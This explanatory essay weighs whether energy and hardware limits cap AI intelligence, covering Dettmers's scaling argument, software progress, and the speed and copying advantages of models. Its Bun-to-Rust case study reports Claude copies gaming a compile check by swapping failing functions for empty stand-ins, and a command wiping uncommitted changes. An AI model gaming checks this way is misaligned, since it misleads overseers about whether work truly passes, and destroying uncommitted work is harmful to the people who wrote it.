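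Different assumptions can reverse the result. NVIDIA estimates that AI agents need up to 15 times as many tokens as simpler applications, which would raise the chips' energy use to 60,000 joules. If the chips also spent most of their time waiting for memory and used ten times as much energy per FLOP, the total would be 600,000 joules, about four times what the brain uses. Counting the person's whole body instead of only the brain would raise the human total to 720,000 joules over the two hours.

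One could also count only the extra energy that thinking takes. A mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent, or 7,200 joules in this case, which is close to the AI system's 4,000. But this count may leave out part of the work, because Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, a review in Current Biology, that the brain's background activity at rest reduces the energy it needs when busy.

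Chiel and colleagues consider the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI, "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures" because of the energy it would need. They cite Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the energy needed to imitate a brain. That estimate is based on a detailed simulation of neurons, which an AI system doesn't need in order to write a summary.

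### Energy for learning

The brain has its clearest advantage in training. It uses about 13 billion joules, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours, in its first 20 years. If training a large language model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs at 1,000 femtojoules each, it uses 10<sup>14</sup> joules, enough to run about 8,000 brains for 20 years. This fits Toyoizumi and colleagues' statement that brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn.

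Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, lists inefficient use of energy and data among three main gaps in current AI. NVIDIA's example of a large training run uses 100 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words in 20 years, several hundred thousand times fewer. People also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution had shaped their brains before they were born, so the two totals are not fully comparable.

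A company can train a model once and use it for any number of tasks. Training adds 100,000 joules to each summary if the model writes a billion of them, and only 1,000 if it writes 100 billion. The energy a person's brain uses while growing up must also be counted towards their later work. Over a career of 80,000 hours, the brain's first 20 years add about 315,000 joules to a two-hour task, more than twice what the brain uses during the task.

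## Whether a limit on computing is a limit on intelligence

Even if brains and chips were both close to the physical limits on computing, a machine that was much larger than a brain or ran better software could still be far more intelligent than a person. Anyone arguing that a limit on computing is also a limit on intelligence has to rule out both possibilities, as Dettmers tries to do in his December 2025 essay.

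### Dettmers's argument

The argument of Dettmers has four premises:

1. Computation is physical. A computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them, and moving them takes time and energy.
2. Human brains have reached a boundary set by the energy a mother can supply.
3. Chips are nearly as good as they can be.
4. Linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward costs several times as much as the one before.

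He concludes that superintelligence will not happen because an AI trying to improve itself would face the same growing need for resources as human engineers. It might fill gaps in what AI can do, but it would not extend the frontier.

The premise about brains doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't apply to machines. The argument depends on the claims about chips and diminishing returns.

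Dettmers starts his discussion of chips with the memory wall. He says a designer could easily build a chip capable of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough. The larger memories on a processor use the same technology as the small ones but are slower, mainly because signals have further to travel. He also says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain thin wire, but engineers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to the length.

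He thinks chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. He expects the gains from better links between the chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, close to physically optimal, because it combines nearby information and gathers distant information in about the simplest ways possible.

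Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, should write more than 90 per cent of code and text. But he doesn't count a system as AGI unless it can also do physical work.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. His main point, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is that AI companies waste most of the capacity of their existing chips. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips running finished models often use less than 10 per cent.

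Perfect use of the same hardware would make training five times as fast. Fu also recommends training with 4-bit numbers, which take about half as much energy per operation as 8-bit ones on NVIDIA's Rubin. Together these would give the tenfold gain he thinks is available. He adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect what the newest hardware could do.

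Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same fact, which is that chips often sit idle while they wait for data. They disagree about how much programmers can do about it. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed how much moving data limits performance, while Fu stressed the capacity that better software could recover.

Hardware has also kept improving where Dettmers sees the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that total capacity for running AI agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents therefore rose by about three-quarters for each unit of arithmetic. Dettmers has a stronger case on arithmetic, where the energy per 16-bit operation has fallen little since 2022, but even so, conventional chips could probably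 become more than a hundred times as efficient at it.

If Dettmers is right about everything else, Fu's tenfold gain from better use of chips would only postpone the end of progress. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

### Efficiency and size

An animal's food supply limits how large its brain can grow, but a company can add computing power by building another data centre. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, is as much power as 50 million human brains use.

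Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, or $760 up front and $18 a year for every 20 watts. Suppose, as Byrnes did in his exchange with Cannell, that a machine as capable as a person needed 1,000 times the brain's power. The data centre could run 50,000 such machines, each costing $760,000 to build and $18,000 a year to run. Such an inefficient machine would be physically possible but expensive, mostly because of the hardware rather than the electricity.

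This refutes the simplest version of the argument, in which a limit on operations per joule directly limits intelligence. A machine with the power of 50 million brains would not necessarily be 50 million times as intelligent as a person, and it's unclear whether that comparison means anything. The machine may gain very little from most of that power.

### Diminishing returns

Dettmers gives a physical reason and an intellectual one for expecting small gains. Resources take up space, so the more of them a project needs, the harder it is to bring them together. Ideas within a field also overlap, so a new idea is usually a small refinement of an old one. He points to particle physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out.

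A simple formula expresses the pattern he has in mind:

score = a + b log<sub>10</sub> C.

In the formula score = a + b log₁₀ C, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in C adds b points to the score. If b is 10, raising a score from 50 to 80 takes a thousand times as much computing.

This is a serious obstacle to growth, but the formula has no ceiling and no term for human ability, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stop near human level rather than far above it. Chess programs have long had diminishing returns from faster hardware, but one beat the world champion in 1997, and they kept improving until no human could compete with them.

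A small improvement on one measure can also be a large one on another. If a job has 100 steps and a machine gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises that figure to 90 per cent.

The need to communicate is another obstacle. A report from July 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. If 5 per cent of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times faster than one worker could. Large training runs have a similar problem, because the chips have to keep exchanging their results.

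Human organisations face the same difficulty, so it doesn't limit intelligence to the level of one person, or even of a large research institute. Diminishing returns and communication make it unlikely that intelligence grows in proportion to size, but they don't determine how far it could exceed human intelligence.

### The room left in software

Dettmers's argument also requires that software improvements be nearly exhausted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves that amount, the same chips can in effect do twice as much.

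Estimates of how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites an earlier finding that the computing needed to train a model of given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 to 2025, the essay estimates a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers seem to have used enormous amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient beside them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models and tests on one scale, gives a more moderate figure of about sixfold a year.

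Prices for using AI have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could answer 75 per cent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Across all the tests, the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year. That is about six times as fast as the price of computing fell, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the drop.

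Better software may not account for all the rest. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. This would help explain why the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Investors also cover some companies' losses, which may keep prices below what the service costs to provide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates for particular tests and levels of performance that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. All these figures are for matching a score that another model has already reached, which is easier than setting a new record.

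More direct evidence comes from inside an AI company. Jared Kaplan, the physicist who called the Landauer ceiling on the brain useful, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to train, though Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may have used more.

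Kaplan's data also show how a model can improve without getting better at predicting text. Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The models ran under different test settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large.

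A freeze on hardware would also slow software progress, because researchers need computing to test new methods, and some methods save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The formula for diminishing returns gives a rough idea of what would happen if chips stopped improving altogether. Suppose a company's spending on computing grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, and software becomes three times as efficient. Effective computing then grows 12-fold a year. Because the score depends on the logarithm, the two contributions add up:

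log<sub>10</sub> 12 = log<sub>10</sub> 4 + log<sub>10</sub> 3, or 1.08 = 0.60 + 0.48.

If spending then stopped growing as well, the score would keep rising at 44 per cent of its earlier pace. If software improved sixfold a year, the figure would be 56 per cent.

Dettmers is right that spending cannot keep growing exponentially for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and three more fourfold increases would take that past $2.5 trillion, or about a twelfth of the American economy. But his conclusion also requires software progress to stop at about the same time, and Kaplan's data are evidence against that.

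Software progress must end somewhere, and Cannell thinks the brain is already near the end. If so, present AI is still far from it. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs in its first 20 years, roughly 160 times fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>, and it learns from far less text. Evolution gave the brain a head start that a new model lacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better methods exist.

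Even on Cannell's view, a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a brain could have the advantage of much more memory and computing to learn with. Evolution also adapted the brain to the problems our ancestors faced, so machines may be able to do better at others, such as algebra.

### Problems that more computing does not solve

Intelligence might level off for reasons unrelated to energy. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the problem's size that no computer can keep up. A puzzle with n yes-or-no choices has 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations. If the only way to solve it is to try them all, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more choices in the same time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million.

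Bremermann used chess to make this point, but chess programs beat people without examining every sequence of moves, because winning requires only better moves than the opponent's, not perfect ones. Many practical problems don't need perfect solutions either. For example, fast methods can find routes for a delivery company's vans that are nearly as short as possible. Exponential growth therefore limits perfect solutions much more than it limits how much one planner can outperform another.

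Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a different way. Tiny errors in measuring the present state keep doubling until they spoil the forecast. If an error doubles every D days, the forecast remains useful for

T = D log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error / initial error).

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning cannot replace the missing accuracy, but it can help in choosing plans that work under many possible outcomes, or in changing a plan quickly when the forecast is wrong.

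A lack of data can also stop an intelligent machine. An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit, so it takes at least 20 such experiments to find the right one of a million equally likely hypotheses. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, the search takes at least 20 months. How much longer it takes depends a good deal on skill. A researcher whose experiments each rule out only a tenth of the remaining hypotheses would need about 131 of them, or nearly 11 years.

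Two of Dettmers's better points do not depend on brains or chips being near a limit on energy. He argues that robots will improve slowly because data from the physical world are expensive to collect, and that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of memory chips. The second claim is probably too strong, because choosing experiments well can save a lot of time, but testing and manufacturing would still take time.

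People face the same obstacles, so the room for improvement over the best human experts will differ from field to field. It may be small in long-range weather forecasting and very large in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment.

### What AI could do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

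The proof is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that AI can fill gaps but not extend the frontier. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years before one of them, working with Claude on present-day chips, succeeded. The proof doesn't show that Claude is more intelligent than people, or even that Claude could have found it alone.

Three days earlier, Epoch AI had published a less flattering result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. They included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They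 also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why results like these lag behind scores on standard tests. Those tests mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically for them. Real work also involves finding out what the task requires and choosing the right tools. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he gave it. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were averaging 65 per cent on a larger set of tasks.

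Dettmers had a similar experience with email. He spent more than 100 hours building a system of agents to sort messages and draft replies, then timed himself and found he was faster with ordinary Gmail. He still had to read and correct everything the agents wrote.

Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, if AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The model often works at expert level but remains well behind people in some parts of many tasks. It is much further from AGI under Dettmers's definition, which includes physical work.

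A model can therefore help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics and still plan a research project poorly. This may be because Lean automatically checks every step for mistakes, while there is no automatic check for whether a report emphasises the right finding. More computing might help a model that stops at its first attempt, but it wouldn't train the model to recognise better work. The weaknesses Hong found look more like problems of training than signs that the hardware has reached a physical limit.

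### Dettmers's forecast a year later

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Scaling here means improving AI by using more computing. He had also suggested, three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, that Gemini might mark a plateau.

AI capabilities did not plateau afterward. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that within a year GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 164. The exact difference is uncertain because in November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three out of four measures and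 credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The companies already have stronger models than the ones they have released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's essay, describes three that Anthropic has not released. The latest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

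It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from scaling, since Kaplan credits algorithms with most of it. Dettmers had partly allowed for this when he warned that expensive hardware would become a liability if research and software improved AI more than scaling did. But he also thought the transformer was nearly optimal and that even a superintelligence could not improve neural networks much. Those views fit poorly with a year of large gains from software.

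One finding partly supports him. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measured capability has not sped up nearly as much. Researchers disagree about why, but diminishing returns would produce this pattern.

The longer of Dettmers's two deadlines runs until December 2027, and a slowdown before then might have nothing to do with physics. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits and keep their models within them until the companies can better understand and monitor how AI behaves. Kaplan wrote his essay in response and said he was eager to work on shared measures. If companies hold back for that reason, scaling could stop on Dettmers's schedule even though chips, energy and software all had room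 to improve.

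## What machines gain from speed and copying

Even if AI stopped improving, models would still work faster than people, and a company could still run as many copies of one as its chips allow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated speed and numbers as separate routes to superhuman performance, since neither requires a machine to have better ideas than a person. He wrote that a mind running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

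### Switching speed and thinking speed

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks a few billion times, so chips switch roughly a million times faster. That doesn't mean a machine thinks a million times faster than a person.

At 60 tokens a second, a typical speed for a leading model, a chip running at two billion ticks a second goes through 33 million of them per token. A neuron could fire at most 17 times in that period. A person can recognise an object in about half a second, which leaves time for at most 500 spikes in a row, or about 50 at the rate Yudkowsky and Soares use. The chip uses up most of its speed advantage because it reuses the same circuits for one weight after another and often waits for memory, while the brain's synapses can all work at once.

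Slow neurons don't fully explain slow behaviour either. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Speech at a comfortable pace comes to 13 bits a second. One champion studied a scrambled Rubik's Cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The paper's examples range from 5 to 50 bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person acts on. Zheng and Meister consider the slowness unexplained.

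*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that their figure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. It doesn't measure how much the brain computes. One eye takes in about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the brain does much parallel work to extract the few that matter.

The easiest speed to measure in a model is how fast it writes. *Claude Fable 5.1*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 55 to 69 tokens a second for that model, depending on its effort setting, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 for that one. Models write much faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on chips made by Cerebras. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports a measured speed of 981 tokens a second for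 Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The table assumes that a token is three-quarters of a word and takes the human speeds from Zheng and Meister.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | | 120 | 0.75 |
| Speech | | 160 | 1 |
| Reading | | 340–540 | 2–3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 | 13–14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 2,500–3,100 | 15–19 |
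| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 210 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | 280 |

These speeds are well short of the tens of thousands of times human speed that Yudkowsky and Soares think possible. The models' advantage in thinking speed is smaller still, because a model writes out most of its reasoning and a person doesn't. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 19 minutes on an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests. At 45 tokens a second, that is about 52,000 tokens, which a fast typist would need more than five hours to produce. A person might well solve the same problem with half a page of notes.

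### What extra speed costs

Cannell thinks brains are slow in order to save energy. In *Brain Efficiency* he calculates that even at the brain's very low voltage, a digital circuit could switch around a million times a second, a thousand times faster than a neuron. But power use rises in proportion to speed. If a brain-like machine uses 10 watts at a thousand steps a second (a kilohertz), it uses 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz.

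This calculation assumes that the machine copies the brain's design, with separate hardware for each synapse, and speeds up every part together. It also assumes that an operation takes the same energy at any speed, which favors fast machines because quicker switching usually needs a higher voltage. The most disputed assumption is that the brain's 10 watts is already close to the practical minimum. If better wiring could cut that a hundredfold, the gigahertz machine would need 100 kilowatts.

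Even on Cannell's figures, a thought takes no more energy at high speed, because the megahertz machine draws a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time. Ten megawatts would be impossible for an animal, but it is only 1 per cent of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. Heat is a bigger obstacle. Removing 10 megawatts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 14,000 litres a minute, far too much to push through something the size of a brain. Engineers would have to spread the machine over a room, which is possible because light can cross a room in much less than one megahertz cycle.

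Cannell concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. He is comparing two machines, either of which could still be much faster than a person.

Cannell also describes a trade between speed and memory. Suppose a machine has enough power to use 10<sup>14</sup> weights a second. It can hold 10<sup>14</sup> weights and use each once a second, or hold 100,000 and use each a billion times a second. Cannell thinks the large, slow machine is more capable, because a machine that learns has to store what it has learned. AI companies make this trade too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, partly because it is a smaller version of another model. Companies can also gain speed by using special hardware, which lets Kimi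 K2.6 nearly match that rate with a trillion weights.

Customers can already pay for speed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. If the normal mode writes 60 tokens a second, an hour of continuous writing costs about $9 in normal mode and $43 in fast mode at top speed.

Yudkowsky argues that fast steps should also reduce the total computation intelligence needs. A fast machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the parallel steps in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't speed up a long chain of steps. He therefore expects that a skilled builder who could run a billion operations a second in sequence, instead of a hundred, would need fewer operations overall. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a chip with almost 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them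 if it does one thing at a time, and that working AI systems are shallow, highly parallel networks.

Cannell is right about how chips get their power, but reasoning models have weakened his second point. If each of GPT-6 Astra's 52,000 tokens passes through 100 layers, a guess at a typical number, the chain is about five million steps long. At 100 steps a second, a brain would need 14 hours for that chain, compared with 19 minutes for the model. Today's AI does rely on long chains, but this doesn't show that long chains reduce the total computing.

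### Copying a trained model

A person takes about 20 years to grow up and often another ten to become an expert, and nobody can copy the result. Kaj Sotala listed copying among the main advantages of digital minds in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), because a copy starts with everything the original has learned. A trained model is a file of numbers. With a trillion weights of one byte each, it would take 80 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. By Zheng and Meister's reckoning, a person who memorised at full speed day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, under half a per cent of that file. (The file surely contains a great deal of redundancy, so the comparison flatters the model.)

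An operator can also pause a model mid-task, save its state and restore it later, or run several copies from the same saved state and keep the best result. A person who has taken a wrong approach can't restore their brain to an earlier state.

These gains depend on digital hardware. Digital chips run the same program in the same way, so what a model has learned outlives any particular machine. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton contrasted this with "mortal computation", in which a computer would learn to use the quirks of its own analog circuits. Such a computer might need far less energy, but its weights would be useless in any other machine, and its knowledge would be lost when it broke. Brains are mortal in this sense. If Hinton is right, some of the extra energy that chips use goes toward making what they learn copyable.

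People pass on knowledge mainly through language, at perhaps 13 bits a second. Copies of a model can pool what they learn by exchanging changes to their weights. During training, many copies work through different pieces of text, and each calculates how every weight should change. The system averages the results and all the copies apply the same update, so every copy learns from text that only one of them processed. The benefit shrinks as more copies join, because many of them learn much the same thing. If copies train separately for a long time, their weights can also diverge so far that averaging them gives a poor model.

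Once a company releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed during use. Copies of the model then have to share what they find out through written notes, as people do, though they read and write much faster than people.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token of text, and running a model takes about two. Hardware that can train a model on D tokens in T seconds can therefore run about

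N = 3Du/(Ts)

copies of it, where s is the number of tokens each copy processes per second and u is how efficiently the chips run a model compared with how efficiently they train one. The model's size cancels out.

NVIDIA gives the example of a training run with 100 trillion tokens. If the run lasts 100 days and u is one half, based on Fu's figures of 20 per cent use in training and 10 per cent in running, the hardware could then process 17 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 290,000 copies at 60 tokens a second each, or 23,000 at 750 tokens a second.

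Estimating the power requires guessing the model's size. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, training takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, in line with Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup>. About 8,800 Rubin chips could do that in 100 days of 16-bit arithmetic. After training, each chip could run 33 copies of the model. If a chip and the equipment around it use 2,500 watts, each copy uses 76 watts, about as much as a resting human body. Memory seems to allow this too, since Rubin can read its entire 288 gigabytes about 67 times a second, and each copy needs this at most 60 times a second.

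The total could easily be several times higher or lower. Spreading the training over 200 days would halve the number of chips, and so the number of copies, while adding a long stage of reinforcement learning would require more chips. The 290,000 copies are also not equivalent to 290,000 employees, because a copy works day and night but may need many attempts at something a person does in one, or fail at it altogether.

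### Work that copies cannot divide

A large workforce helps only with work that it can share out. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule for this. If a fraction f of a job has to happen in sequence, and n workers share the rest equally, they finish

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

times faster than one worker. When f is 5 per cent, 64 copies finish about 15 times faster, and 290,000 copies just under 20 times faster. Almost all the benefit comes from the first few hundred.

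Faster copies can also shorten the sequential part of a project if that part consists of thinking. Suppose a project takes one person 100 weeks, with 80 spent on work that others could share, 15 on thinking that has to happen in order, and 5 on waiting for experiments.

| Workers | Shared work (weeks) | Sequential thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
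| 64 copies at human speed | 1.3 | 15 | 5 | 21.3 |
| One copy at ten times human speed | 8 | 1.5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 64 copies at ten times human speed | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.6 |

Here one fast copy beats 64 slow ones. With 64 fast copies, the experiments take up three-quarters of the remaining time, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell culture. A faster model can shorten some waits, though. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. OpenAI says that Ultrafast now lets them go through several rounds in a working day. This works when the model causes the delay, but it wouldn't help if the experiment itself had to run all night.

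### Sixty-four copies on one program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) gives a rare detailed record of AI copies working together. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many mistakes in handling memory. The project took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or about 33 times as long.

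About two minutes into the first full run, the copies got in each other's way. One set aside unfinished work in the shared files, another brought it back, and a command then wiped uncommitted changes. Giving each copy its own set of files would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the dangerous commands and had groups of 16 share four sets. A single slow search could still freeze the disk for minutes. The copies shared knowledge through two documents, a guide to translating Zig into Rust and a table describing how long the program needs each piece of data.

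The copies could easily divide the work of translating the files. The project's log shows nearly 800,000 new lines on the first full day, though none of them worked yet. The copies spent most of the remaining time making the parts fit together. Untangling sections of code that depended on one another exposed about 16,000 errors. After fixing those, the copies had to get the program to start and then pass its tests.

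Claude wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, an average of 726 a second. About 12 copies writing without a break at Fable 5.1's measured speed could have produced that, so Sumner's copies presumably spent much of the time reading code, waiting for tests or not running at all. Sumner mostly used an early version of Fable 5, which may have run at a different speed.

Sumner works for Anthropic and made the estimate of three engineers for a year himself, but the result is easy to check. The new version passed the existing tests, which make more than a million checks, on every system Bun supports. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer, evidence that the company was already distributing the new version.

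The job suited copies unusually well because the old program defined the right answer, its 1,448 files divided the work into natural units, and the tests caught mistakes automatically. A team designing a new product has to decide what the product should do, and 64 copies can't each decide that separately.

### Shared mistakes and scarce chips

Copies have the same weaknesses. When Sumner told the copies of Claude to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. One change to the instructions stopped this in all the copies within a few hours. Sixty-four people would be less likely to share a habit like this, but a manager would have more trouble correcting it if they did.

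Sumner had at least two fresh copies review each change. He showed them only the new code, without its author's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. They caught serious bugs, including one that would have released the same memory twice, but 19 known faults still got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, necessary code was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs.

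Adding identical reviewers may not help much, because they can all miss the same bugs. Suppose one reviewer misses 10 per cent of bugs. Two reviewers whose misses are independent would both miss only 1 per cent. But if every copy overlooks half of the bugs that a single reviewer misses, two copies miss 5.3 per cent, and a hundred copies still miss 5 per cent. Tests, people and differently trained models are useful because they fail in different ways.

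Every running copy also needs hardware. At 76 watts each, a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 13 million copies. Epoch AI puts the cost of building one at $38 billion, or about $2,900 per copy. Copying the file is nearly free, but chips take months or years to order and build. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs a day in total. The supply has grown a lot since then, but in August 2026 OpenAI still offered Ultrafast only to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. Until more chips are available, more efficient software is the quickest way to run more copies.
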